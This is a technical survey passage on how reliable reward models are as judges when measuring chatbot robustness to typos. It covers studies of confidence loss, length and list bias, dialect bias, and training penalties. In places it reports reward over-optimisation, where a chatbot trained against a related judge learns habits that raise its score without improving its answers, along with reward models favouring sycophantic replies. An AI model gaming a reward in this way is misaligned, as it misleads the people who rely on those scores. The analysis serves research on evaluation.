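### Typos in the prompt alone

*Reward Auditor* (ICML 2026) provides the best evidence on how ordinary typos in the prompt alone affect reward models. It covers 26 reward models and ten kinds of alteration, five to the prompt and five to the answers, using preference pairs from RM-Bench, a test similar to RewardBench.

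For each pair, the program calculates the judge's confidence in the better answer before and after the alteration. It summarises the drops in confidence as a paired effect size and applies a sign-flip test. This detects a loss of confidence even if none of the judge's choices change.

On ordinary chat prompts, the published results for the five prompt alterations come to this:

| Change to the prompt | Models with a significant loss of confidence (out of 26) | Largest effect size |
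|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks for emphasis | 2 | 0.31 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 | 0.25 |
| Random username at the end | 12 | 0.51 |
| Random web link at the end | 13 | 0.53 |
| Typos | 11 | 0.39 |

Typos in the prompt had a detectable effect on fewer than half of the reward models. The effect was largest for GRM-Llama3-8B, at 0.39. That corresponds to a loss of confidence on roughly 65% of the pairs and a gain on the rest, though this estimate assumes that the changes in confidence are normally distributed, which they often aren't.

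Surprisingly, a meaningless username or link did at least as much harm as typos, even though it doesn't make the question harder to understand. When Wu and colleagues added similar usernames and links, no model lost more than about 2 points of ranking accuracy. They also added them to the answers, so the tests differ slightly, but the comparison suggests that a reward model's confidence can fall well before its ranking accuracy does.

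Changes to the answers caused more trouble. Replacing words in the answers with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of the 26 models, and translating the answers did so for 22. Adding Markdown formatting affected nine, and expanding the answers affected only four. (The text of the paper says that 21 models failed on both the prompt side and the answer side, but its table supports only 15.)

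Some of the synonym result may come from careless substitutions, which can make an answer less accurate or harder to read. But the substitutions affect both answers in a pair, and bad synonyms alone can't easily explain a large loss across so many models.

The same reward models were also much more stable on maths and programming than on chat and safety questions. This is unfortunate because they are needed more for open questions, whereas much of maths and programming can already be marked with answer keys and automatic checks.

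### Five judges in both studies

Five of the scalar models appear in both reWordBench and *Reward Auditor*, so we can compare typos everywhere with typos in the prompt alone.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost with typos in prompt and answers (points) | Effect size with typos in the prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 17 | 0.17 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 8 | 0.39 (significant) |
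| InternLM2-20B | 7 | 0.26 (significant) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 4 | 0.23 (significant) |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0 | −0.06 |

Four of the five models rank in the same order on both measures. The exception is the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which loses by far the most accuracy when typos appear in both the prompt and the answers, but has only a modest effect size when they appear only in the prompt. The obvious explanation is that typos in the answers cause most of the loss. If so, the model might still be a reasonable judge for a robustness test, because chatbots rarely misspell words in their replies, and its reWordBench result would be a poor reason to reject it.

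This comparison should be treated with caution because the two studies use different preference pairs and make their typos differently. The missing significance mark for the Skywork model is also weak evidence of no effect. The table marks some effects of 0.17 as significant and not others, possibly because the paper's correction for multiple testing sets a separate threshold for each test. The Skywork result is best read as a small loss of confidence rather than no loss.

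### Does a loss of confidence matter?

*Reward Auditor* supports its choice of measure with a training experiment. It takes five reward models with stable confidence and five with unstable confidence, and uses each to train two copies of a Llama 3 chatbot, one on clean text and the other on altered prompts and answers. GPT-5 then compares the two copies' answers to 100 prompts.

The less stable the reward model's confidence, the worse the chatbot from the altered training did against the one trained without the alteration. The rank correlation between instability and performance was −0.88, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The change in the reward model's ranking accuracy had a correlation with performance of only −0.26, which was not significant. The paper concludes that unstable confidence predicts poor chatbot performance far better than a change in accuracy does.

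That claim is probably too strong. The ten reward models were chosen from the two ends of the confidence scale, which tends to inflate the correlation with confidence without similarly inflating the correlation with accuracy. Ten reward models are also too few for a correlation of −0.26 to rule out a moderate relationship. And training a chatbot with a reward model tests the reward model more harshly than using it to score a chatbot, because training pushes the chatbot toward answers that the reward model overrates. Still, it's reasonable to prefer a measure that detects small changes, because robustness tests often look for them.

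### What this means for a robustness test

A researcher who shows the judge only clean prompts can ignore the results on usernames, ciphers and typos in prompts.

The results on reworded answers still apply, though, because a model's answers to a clean prompt and a misspelled one nearly always differ in wording, even when they are equally good. A judge whose scores change with synonyms will score them differently. Over many prompts, this should favour the clean answer about as often as the other, so it will mostly cancel in the mean paired difference. It won't cancel if typos shift the evaluated model towards a style that the judge scores lower, such as opening every reply with an apology for not understanding.

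If the reward model scores both answers with the perturbed prompt, any shrinking of the gap between their scores makes the damage look too small. In the invented example at the start of this section, the better answer led by 1.5 points when scored with the clean prompt and by 0.3 with the misspelled one. If the better answer were the evaluated model's reply to the clean prompt and the worse one its reply to the misspelled prompt, the researcher would measure only a fifth of the damage.

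TREvaL is vulnerable to all of this, and also to shifts in the overall level of a judge's scores. No published figure shows how much typos in a prompt shift that level. Rescoring a few hundred clean answers alongside the misspelled prompts would be enough to measure it. If the average change were close to zero, TREvaL's comparison would be much more credible for that judge and that kind of typo.

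### Training a steadier judge

Developers can also train a reward model to react less to wording. Wu and colleagues did this by having Llama 3 70B paraphrase each answer y in the training data, to give a reworded answer ỹ. They then added a penalty to the usual squared error:

loss = (RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

Here RM is the reward model's score, s is people's rating of the answer, and α, which was set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty. If people rated an answer 3 and the reward model scores it 3.0 but its paraphrase 2.5, the ordinary error is zero and the penalty is 10 × 0.5² = 2.5. Training can reduce the penalty only by moving the two scores closer together.

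They compared the result with an otherwise similar reward model trained without the penalty. These are the ranking accuracies in per cent, averaged over the alterations:

| Type of prompt | Standard: original | Standard: altered | Drop | With penalty: original | With penalty: altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 |
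| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 84.9 | 69.1 | 15.8 |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy for every type of prompt, and nearly halved it on Chat Hard, which consists of conversations where the difference between the answers is subtle. But more than half of the reduction on Chat Hard came from the reward model doing worse on the original pairs, where its accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Its accuracy on the altered pairs rose by 3.6 points.

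On Safety, the gap between original and altered pairs narrowed only because the penalised model lost more accuracy on the originals. Its accuracy was 78.9% on the original pairs, down from 84.6% without the penalty, and 73.1% on the altered ones, down from 75.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because their training data had no safety examples. The narrower gap reflects the same floor effect that makes a weak chatbot look robust to typos.

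The penalty trains the reward model to ignore paraphrasing, but on Chat Hard it reduced the accuracy drop from paraphrases only from 6.6 points to 6.4, while the drop from all the other alterations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. On Chat, the paraphrase drop fell from 5.0 to 1.4. The paraphrases in Chat Hard may have blurred the subtle differences between the answers, in which case more training would not restore the accuracy.

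A simpler method is to add the paraphrases to the training data as extra answers with the same ratings. This cut the Chat Hard drop to 12.9 points, but accuracy on the altered pairs rose by only half a point, to 54.6%. The explicit penalty did better. When the reward model trained with this penalty picked the best of 64 answers from a chatbot, a prompted LLM judge preferred its choices to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases.

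For a robustness test, the penalty has the wrong target. It keeps the prompt the same and rewords the answer. A judge that has to read misspelled prompts would need the opposite:

(RM(x, y) − RM(x′, y))²

Comparing the scores of one answer under two versions of its prompt would also discourage the shifts in score level that ordinary preference training does not penalize. Wu and colleagues tried paraphrasing prompts in preliminary experiments and report that it worked less well, without giving figures, but they were trying to improve ranking across many kinds of alteration. The idea is worth trying again, with typos in place of paraphrases, for someone who needs comparable scores for clean and misspelled prompts.

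### Teaching the judge what to notice

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, CROME, which trains the reward model to detect harmful changes as well as ignore harmless ones.

First, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a given question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The reward model therefore trains on many pairs that differ mainly in one important quality.

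To teach it what to ignore, they attach two answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. An answer about dolphins and an answer about sharks are equally useless to someone who asked about tax, however well written either of them is. The loss for such a pair is

tie loss = −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. The reward model can't satisfy it by preferring the longer or better formatted answer.

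This training could help with one of the weaknesses described above. A reward model that scores answers by their style gives too much credit to a fluent answer about a Serbian village, even though it misses the question. After the training, the model should at least give similar scores to all answers that miss the question, whatever their style. Nobody has checked whether that holds for answers to misspelled prompts.

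Srivastava and colleagues compared CROME with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also uses answers taken out of context. They had to reconstruct the reWordBench alterations, because the benchmark itself was not yet public. In one version, which used an openly available model to write the new training pairs, the averages were as follows:

| Training method | RewardBench (%) | Reconstructed reWordBench (%) | Difference (points) |
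|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 64.7 | 17.9 |
| CROME | 85.2 | 67.9 | 17.3 |

CROME improved accuracy on both the original and the altered pairs, whereas the paraphrase penalty gave up accuracy for stability. CROME's advantage over RRM is mostly higher accuracy overall, though, and the gap in accuracy between original and altered text is almost the same for both methods. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the training pairs, CROME outperformed the other methods on 21 of 23 alterations.

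The gains were largest on safety and reasoning. For the Bradley–Terry version built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, CROME beat RRM by 10.9 points on Safety but scored 0.9 points lower on Chat and 3.3 points lower on Chat Hard. It still beat the ordinary reward model by 7 points on Chat Hard. Open questions like TREvaL's are closest to the chat categories, so CROME's higher average is not a strong reason to choose it over RRM for them.

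For a robustness test where the judge reads clean prompts, CROME's extra accuracy is more useful than the paraphrase penalty's extra stability. The penalty makes more sense when the judge must read altered text, such as when a company scores replies to real users. Even then, the judge is worth testing on the company's own misspelled prompts first, since URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B withstood typos without the penalty.

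## Biases that distort a reward-based robustness measurement

A reward model that is given only clean prompts and handles reworded text well can still score answers for the wrong reasons. For example, many reward models score long answers higher because the preferred answers in their training data were often longer. As Srivastava and colleagues explain, ordinary preference training doesn't require a model to separate what makes an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance, from features that good answers happen to share.

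Such a bias distorts a robustness figure only if typos change the feature in question. Suppose a judge gives an extra 0.1 points per word. If the clean and perturbed answers are equally long, the bonus cancels in the paired difference. If the clean answer has 60 words and the perturbed one has 40, the clean answer gets 2 more bonus points and the loss looks 2 points larger than it is. In general,

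measured loss = real loss + b × (clean amount − perturbed amount)

where the amounts are how much of the feature each answer has, and b is the judge's bonus for each unit of it.

Several studies show which features reward models favour. But Wang and colleagues don't report how typos changed the length or format of the answers in TREvaL, so the direction of each distortion is partly a guess.

### Length

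Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs. The WebGPT set has long answers to general questions, the Stack set has technical questions and uses upvotes to decide the better answer, and the RLCD set has synthetic conversations. The researchers then used RLHF to train chatbots on each reward model's scores.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
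|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Reward model's ranking accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 70 | 80 |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean answer length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain left after allowing for length (%) | 2.0 | 53.4 | 27.2 |

On WebGPT, the longer answer was preferred only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how reward models learn. The models never became confident about most pairs. In the pairs where they did, the longer answer was usually the preferred one, and most of their confident mistakes also favored the longer answer.

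They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards answers only for being close to a target length. The resulting chatbots beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for chatbots trained with the real reward models. Language models picked the winners, and they may favour long answers too.

Balancing the training data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones lowered the correlation between length and reward to −0.13 on WebGPT, but ranking accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

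These results are old, but they are still relevant to TREvaL because its judge, Beaver's reward model, is also old. It descends from Llama-7B, the same model on which Singhal and colleagues built their reward models.

Newer judges still show some of this bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models and three prompted LLM judges on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people compared the two versions for 100 questions per feature. The judges preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time, and their choices often differed from people's.

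If garbled prompts lead to shorter answers, length bias, the reward model's preference for longer answers, makes a language model look less robust than it is. If the language model rambles, or covers several possible meanings of an unclear question, the same bias hides the drop in answer quality.

### The Veronica answers by length

Beaver-7B gave eight different answers to the clean and altered versions of the Veronica question. Here they are in order of score:

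| Answer | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of the name Virginia, meaning "true image" | 45 | 42.4 |
| A Latin name meaning "true image" (clean question) | 37 | 42.3 |
| A name meaning "true image" or "beautiful icon", a variation of Victoria | 23 | 35.7 |
| A Latin name meaning "true image" | 19 | 31.9 |
| A village in Serbia | 19 | 30.6 |
| "Not common or usual ingenuity" | 22 | 25.5 |
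| An explanation of the pronoun "what" | 31 | 21.5 |
| A question about a saying | 12 | 13.9 |

The two 19-word answers differ by only 1.3 points, although the one about the Latin name is correct and the one about the village is useless. The longest answer has the highest score, even though it wrongly derives Veronica from Virginia. Across all eight answers, length and score correlate at 0.71.

This correlation is consistent with a length bias but doesn't prove one, because it comes from a single question and most of the shorter answers are also worse. The long explanation of "what" scored badly, so the judge's scores depended on more than length. The judge was also given a different prompt each time.

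Beaver answered the clean question with a list of security management tools that had about 150 words and scored 91.7. When a swap changed the question to "five management of security tools to overcome computer crime?", Beaver gave another sensible numbered list, but it had only about 30 words and scored 40.8. This loss of 51 points seems large, given that the irrelevant reply about croquet hoops lost 65, though people might well prefer the longer list because it explains each item.

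### Lists and Markdown

Judges also favor lists. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, they preferred an answer in list form to the same content in prose 89.5% of the time. But people preferred the lists nearly as often, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. In the training data, when only one of two answers had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

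If a chatbot answers a clean prompt with a list and a misspelled one with a paragraph, part of the lost reward reflects a change in format that users would mind too. The problem is worse when the reward model weighs format against accuracy. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving nearly 40 reward models pairs of correct and incorrect answers, with each answer written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points.

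This gives nine combinations of styles for each pair. In the "easy" ones the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the "normal" ones both have the same style, and in the "hard" ones the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. These are the ranking accuracies of five of the models, in per cent:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
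| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| InternLM2-20B | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the best average on RM-Bench, but did slightly worse than guessing when style favoured the wrong answer. Accuracy also dropped when Wu and colleagues swapped the format of maths solutions in reWordBench, which again suggests that presentation can sway reward models. The RM-Bench results date from October 2024, so newer reward models may do better.

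These figures probably exaggerate the danger for a robustness test. On chat questions, the concise answers averaged 40 tokens and the detailed ones 350 to 490, and a few typos in a prompt are unlikely to change an answer's length that much. The styles also differ in both length and formatting, so the hard accuracy can't show which of the two caused the judge's errors.

SOLAR did better on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, so it seems to favour plain, short answers. If SOLAR is the judge, a chatbot that writes less when prompts contain typos would look more robust than it is. The other 19 models in the published top twenty tend to favour elaborate answers.

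### Confident falsehoods

A reward model has no answer key, so it can detect a false statement only if it learned the relevant fact in training. To test this with the chat questions in RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write correct answers and versions with factual errors, and people checked both. The top twenty reward models ranked between 56% and 79% of the pairs correctly, averaged over all styles.

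One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave a score of 4.48 to an answer that correctly said the experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

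Reward models can also give vague answers too much credit. On questions about language technology, where answers should be specific, the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs comparing vague and specific answers. They also disagreed on more than half of the pairs testing needless jargon. A chatbot that only partly understands a garbled question may well give a general answer that sounds expert.

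This bias usually makes a model look too robust. If typos turn a true answer into a fluent false one, a judge that misses the error records little or no loss. Beaver's replies to the riddle about a great Islamic scholar who died in 1131 show how large the effect could be. None of these three replies names Omar Khayyam:

| Reply | Words | Score | Drop from the clean score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autobiography in the first person | 89 | 59.3 | 6 |
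| "The famous Islamic scholar and mathematician who died in 115 CE was Al-Karaji" | 13 | 29.9 | 53 |
| "Al-Battani" | 1 | 25.9 | 59 |

The autobiography never gives a name. It begins "I was a great Islamic historian and mathematician", and the narrator claims credit for a history of India written in the 1590s and a treatise on calculus, although calculus did not exist by 1131. None of the three replies would help someone solve the riddle, but their drop rates range from 6% to 59%.

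These are again single cases, and the prompts differ as well as the replies. The autobiography was a reply to a version that said "historian" instead of "scholar", and the reply about Al-Karaji was to one with the wrong year. But the riddle shows that length bias and a tendency to reward falsehoods can affect the reward in opposite directions. A short wrong answer loses a lot of reward and a long one may lose almost none, so the average loss depends partly on which kind of mistake a chatbot tends to make.

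### Agreement with the user

Annotators sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and reward models can learn this preference, known as sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for it with 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time. The reward models chose it about as often, but the prompted LLM judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

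The reward models favored flattery about as often as people did, but largely on different pairs. They disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from two judges choosing at random. In a robustness test, these disagreements would mostly add noise rather than push the average in one direction.

If the judge favours agreement, the direction of the bias depends on the prompt. When typos make the user's opinion unreadable, only the answer to the clean prompt can flatter the user, so the measured loss is too large. But typos can also introduce a mistake that the model goes along with. A reply that asks whether the user meant "Veronica" questions the prompt, while the reply about the village accepts it. If the judge reads the misspelled prompt, it may score the village reply too highly, which makes the measured loss too small. This second effect is more likely in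 TREvaL because its questions rarely express opinions.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained reward models on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always loses. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. Before retraining, the models had not favoured sycophancy or lists more than people did, so the retraining overcorrected them, which is a reason to measure a judge's bias before trying to remove it.

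### Dialect

African American Language is a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. It has its own grammar and pronunciation and isn't misspelled standard English, but a researcher could reasonably include it in a robustness test because a chatbot should answer a question equally well in either variety.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used a program to translate 1,843 RewardBench examples, including the prompts and both answers, into African American Language. All 17 reward models tested became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The loss was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal to the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but after the example was translated and the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred a reply that gave out a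 PIN.

Mire and colleagues also compared scores for the same text in mainstream English and African American Language. On the machine-translated text, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, only six models significantly favoured mainstream English, and nine significantly favoured African American Language.

The evidence that reward models generally score the dialect lower is weaker than the first result suggests. They may have scored the program's translations lower just because the text sounded odd. In an earlier check of one part of the translation method, speakers rated the naturalness of its output at only 3 out of 5. The human-written texts had a different problem. They had no prompts, so the reward models scored them with an empty prompt.

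The paper also reports that the reward models favour replies in mainstream English even when the prompt is in African American Language. A chatbot that answers people in their own dialect would therefore score lower and look less robust than it is. If the chatbot replies in mainstream English to both versions of the prompt, this bias cancels. But the reward model may still be less accurate when it reads the dialect prompt, which can make a real difference between two answers harder to detect.

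### When the judge helped to train the model

Beaver-7B's developers trained it to get high scores from a reward model in the same family as the judge in TREvaL. The other six models don't have this problem.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, describe the process. They started with Alpaca-7B, had crowdworkers compare its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained a reward model and a cost model on the results. They then adjusted the chatbot to

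maximise the average of R(x, y), while keeping the average of C(x, y) + d at or below zero

where C is the cost model's score and d sets how strict the limit on harm is. They repeated the whole cycle three times, training new reward and cost models in each round.

*BeaverTails* (2023), which Wang and colleagues cite for their judge, describes a similar experiment that trains Alpaca-7B against a fixed reward model, then uses the same reward model to compare the answers before and after training. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) also lists the first public Beaver chatbot and its reward model as products of the same team.

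These documents confirm that Beaver's developers trained it against a Beaver reward model. It is less certain that this was the version that scored Beaver in TREvaL, because Wang and colleagues don't say which of the three public versions they used.

Training against a reward model can raise the score without improving the answers, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this with two reward models. A "gold" model took the place of human annotators, and the chatbot trained on scores from a "proxy" model, which was an imperfect imitation of the gold model.

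*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the resulting formula for the gold reward:

gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the chatbot from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold reward peaks at about 1.4 when d is 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is 7.4, while the proxy's score can keep rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the same rise and decline.

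Dai and colleagues report that people found Beaver much more helpful than Alpaca, so at least some of its gain in reward is real. But the proxy's score can overstate real quality well before the peak, so a related judge could score Beaver's clean answers too high even if Beaver isn't past it.

The effect on Beaver's measured robustness depends on whether the inflation persists when prompts contain typos. Suppose Beaver's clean answers deserve 38 points but get 43, and typos cause a real loss of 3 points. If the typos also remove the habits that earn the 5 extra points, the measured loss is 8 points and the drop rate is 19%. If the habits remain, the measured loss is 3 points and the drop rate is 7%, slightly below the 8% that a fair judge would report.

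TREvaL's averages show that Beaver lost most of its lead over Alpaca when the misspellings became heavy:

| Questions | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B | Beaver's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.2 | 43.2 | 6.0 |
| Misspelling, level 1 | 34.7 | 39.0 | 4.3 |
| Misspelling, level 2 | 32.0 | 33.5 | 1.5 |
| Misspelling, level 3 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 0.7 |
| Swapping, level 3 | 33.7 | 38.4 | 4.7 |
| Synonym substitution, level 3 | 35.2 | 40.3 | 5.1 |

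This could be because Beaver had learned habits that score well with the judge and misspellings disrupted them, or because RLHF made Beaver more helpful and it couldn't be helpful about questions it didn't understand. The Llama 2 chat models, which have no such connection to the judge, lost 13 to 17 points at the heaviest level of misspelling, against Beaver's 15, so a model can have a large loss without that connection. But the claim that RLHF makes models less robust depends heavily on this pair, so the connection is worth ruling out as a cause of Beaver's loss.

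### Comparing answers of equal length

The simplest check for length bias is to compare only answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide, compared the average reward before and after RLHF within each group, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to larger groups. A robustness test can do the same with answers to clean and perturbed prompts. If most of the drop in reward disappears, length could explain it.

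Comparing answers of equal length can remove a real loss of quality along with the judge's length bias. A model that understands less of a perturbed question may have less to say, and its answer is then worse because it is shorter. The answers being compared may also come from different questions. For example, the clean prompts with answers in the 20–40 token group may not match the perturbed prompts in that group. Keeping only questions whose clean and perturbed versions get answers of about equal length avoids this mismatch, but probably selects the questions that typos harmed least.

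This check doesn't affect the other biases either. The answers about the Latin name and the Serbian village are both 19 words long, and the judge still gave them nearly the same score.

### Adjusting for length with a regression

A regression uses all the prompts, including those whose answers differ in length. It fits a straight line to the changes in score and length:

R(x, y′) − R(x, y) = a + b × (length of y′ − length of y)

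The slope b estimates how much reward each extra word brings, and a estimates the change in score when both answers are equally long. More terms can account for other features, such as whether each answer contains a list.

For the seven altered Veronica questions that got new answers, the average change in score is −13.5 points. The fitted line has a slope of 0.56 points per word and an intercept, a, of −6.4, so about half of the loss is associated with the change in length. Without the answer about Virginia, a becomes −10.7. Seven answers are too few for this method, but a thousand prompts would give a much more stable fit.

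Like the matched comparison, the regression can't separate a bonus for padding from a fair reward for saying more. Estimating the slope from pairs of answers to the same clean prompt would help. Typos can't cause the differences in length between those answers, so real damage from typos won't affect the slope. The slope will still include the reward for any useful content in the longer answers.

Adjusting for length doesn't remove over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that adding a length penalty to training did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A chatbot can learn other habits that a judge overrates, and a length adjustment doesn't remove their effect on the score.

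### Using several unrelated judges

If a reward model is related to a language model it scores, the test needs a different reward model. Rescoring TREvaL's answers with one that had no part in Beaver's training would show whether Beaver still loses more reward than Alpaca. It is better to use several reward models and compare their win probabilities or effect sizes, because any one of them could score answers in an unusual way.

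Reward models from different companies may still share training data or start from related language models. The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* came from two families of language model, but all four learned from the same Skywork preference data. If all four indicated that a chatbot was fragile, that would be weaker evidence than the same result from four reward models trained on separate data.

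Even unrelated reward models can share a bias, because it comes partly from people's own preferences. In RM-Bench, 19 of the top 20 models lean towards elaborate answers, so most panels would probably penalise a chatbot for becoming brief. Adding SOLAR, which leans the other way, would be a useful test, because if its scores also fell, a preference for long answers would be an unlikely explanation. A panel that agrees could still be missing the same false statements, and checking for that requires people who know the facts or can look them up.

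## How closely reward models agree with human judges

Several reward models can agree with each other and all be wrong, so their scores need to be compared with human judgments. The results of these comparisons vary widely. One reward model matched people's choices on only 57% of answer pairs, slightly better than guessing, yet it ranked twenty chatbots in almost the same order as people did. This is possible because agreement can be measured in several ways, including on individual answer pairs and on overall rankings. Many tests of reward models don't use human judgments at all.

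### Pairs, rankings and whole models

A judge can choose the better of two answers, rank many answers to one prompt, or rank models by averaging over many prompts. Being good at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee being good at the others.

Suppose chatbots A and B both answer ten prompts, and people prefer A's answer on six of them. Two invented judges compare the same answers:

| Prompts | People prefer | Judge 1 prefers | Judge 2 prefers |
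|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A | A | A |
| 5–6 | A | B | B |
| 7–8 | B | A | B |
| 9–10 | B | B | B |
| Wins for A | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Agreement with people | | 60% | 80% |

Judge 2 matches human judgments more often, but both of its mistakes favour B, so it wrongly ranks B as the better chatbot. Judge 1 makes four mistakes, but they cancel out, so it still ranks the right chatbot first.

A judge can also do well on a test of pairs but rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose people rank five answers to one prompt 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a judge ranks them 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. If the test always pairs one of the people's top three answers with one of their bottom two, the judge scores 100%. Kendall's correlation, a common measure for whole rankings, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. This judge gets 7 of the 10 pairs right and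 3 wrong, so its correlation is only 0.4.

Real judges differ in the same way. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part of it contains 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes came from 6,120 people and covered 20 models. These are the results for five judges, where a correlation of 1 means that the judge ranked the 20 models in the same order as people did:

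| Judge | Agreement on pairs (%) | Correlation between model rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 0.88 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 0.76 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8 | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 |

The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model had the lowest agreement with people on pairs of any judge in the experiment. It still ranked the 20 chatbots better than Athene-RM-70B did, so its mistakes must have been spread fairly evenly across them. NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that seems to just prefer longer answers, agreed with people on more pairs than Skywork did but consistently overrated wordy chatbots.

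The kind of agreement that matters depends on what the reward model is used for. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B, then collected 12,190 human votes on the trained versions. Agreement on pairs of responses best predicted which version people would like, while the correlation between model rankings predicted almost nothing. Nine is a small sample, but it makes sense that training depends on getting individual comparisons right.

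A robustness test also compares pairs of answers, but then averages over many prompts, so it can tolerate more mistakes. They still make the damage look smaller. If the clean answer is really better on a share p of the prompts, and the judge is right with probability a whichever answer is better, then

measured share = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

If the answer to the original prompt is better in 60% of pairs (p) and the judge is right 70% of the time (a), the measured share is 0.42 + 0.12, or 54%. The result still shows that typos do harm, but the lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 4. If the judge is equally accurate for every evaluated model, it will rank them correctly by this measure, given enough prompts. If it is wrong more often when the answer to the perturbed prompt is better, as it might be when that answer is shorter, more prompts won't correct the resulting bias.

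### The limit set by human disagreement

Agreement of 66.6% is better than it sounds because people also disagree with each other. InstructGPT's contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. The highest agreement a judge could reach on such data depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

Suppose that for every pair of answers, 84% of people prefer the same one. Two people chosen at random then agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, and a perfect judge, which always picks the majority's favourite, matches a random person's vote 84% of the time. People would also agree with each other 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. A perfect judge would then match half of the votes on the split pairs, so its overall agreement would be 46% + 27% = 73%. For any other mixture of pairs on which people agree 73% of the time, a perfect judge's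 agreement falls between 73% and 84%.

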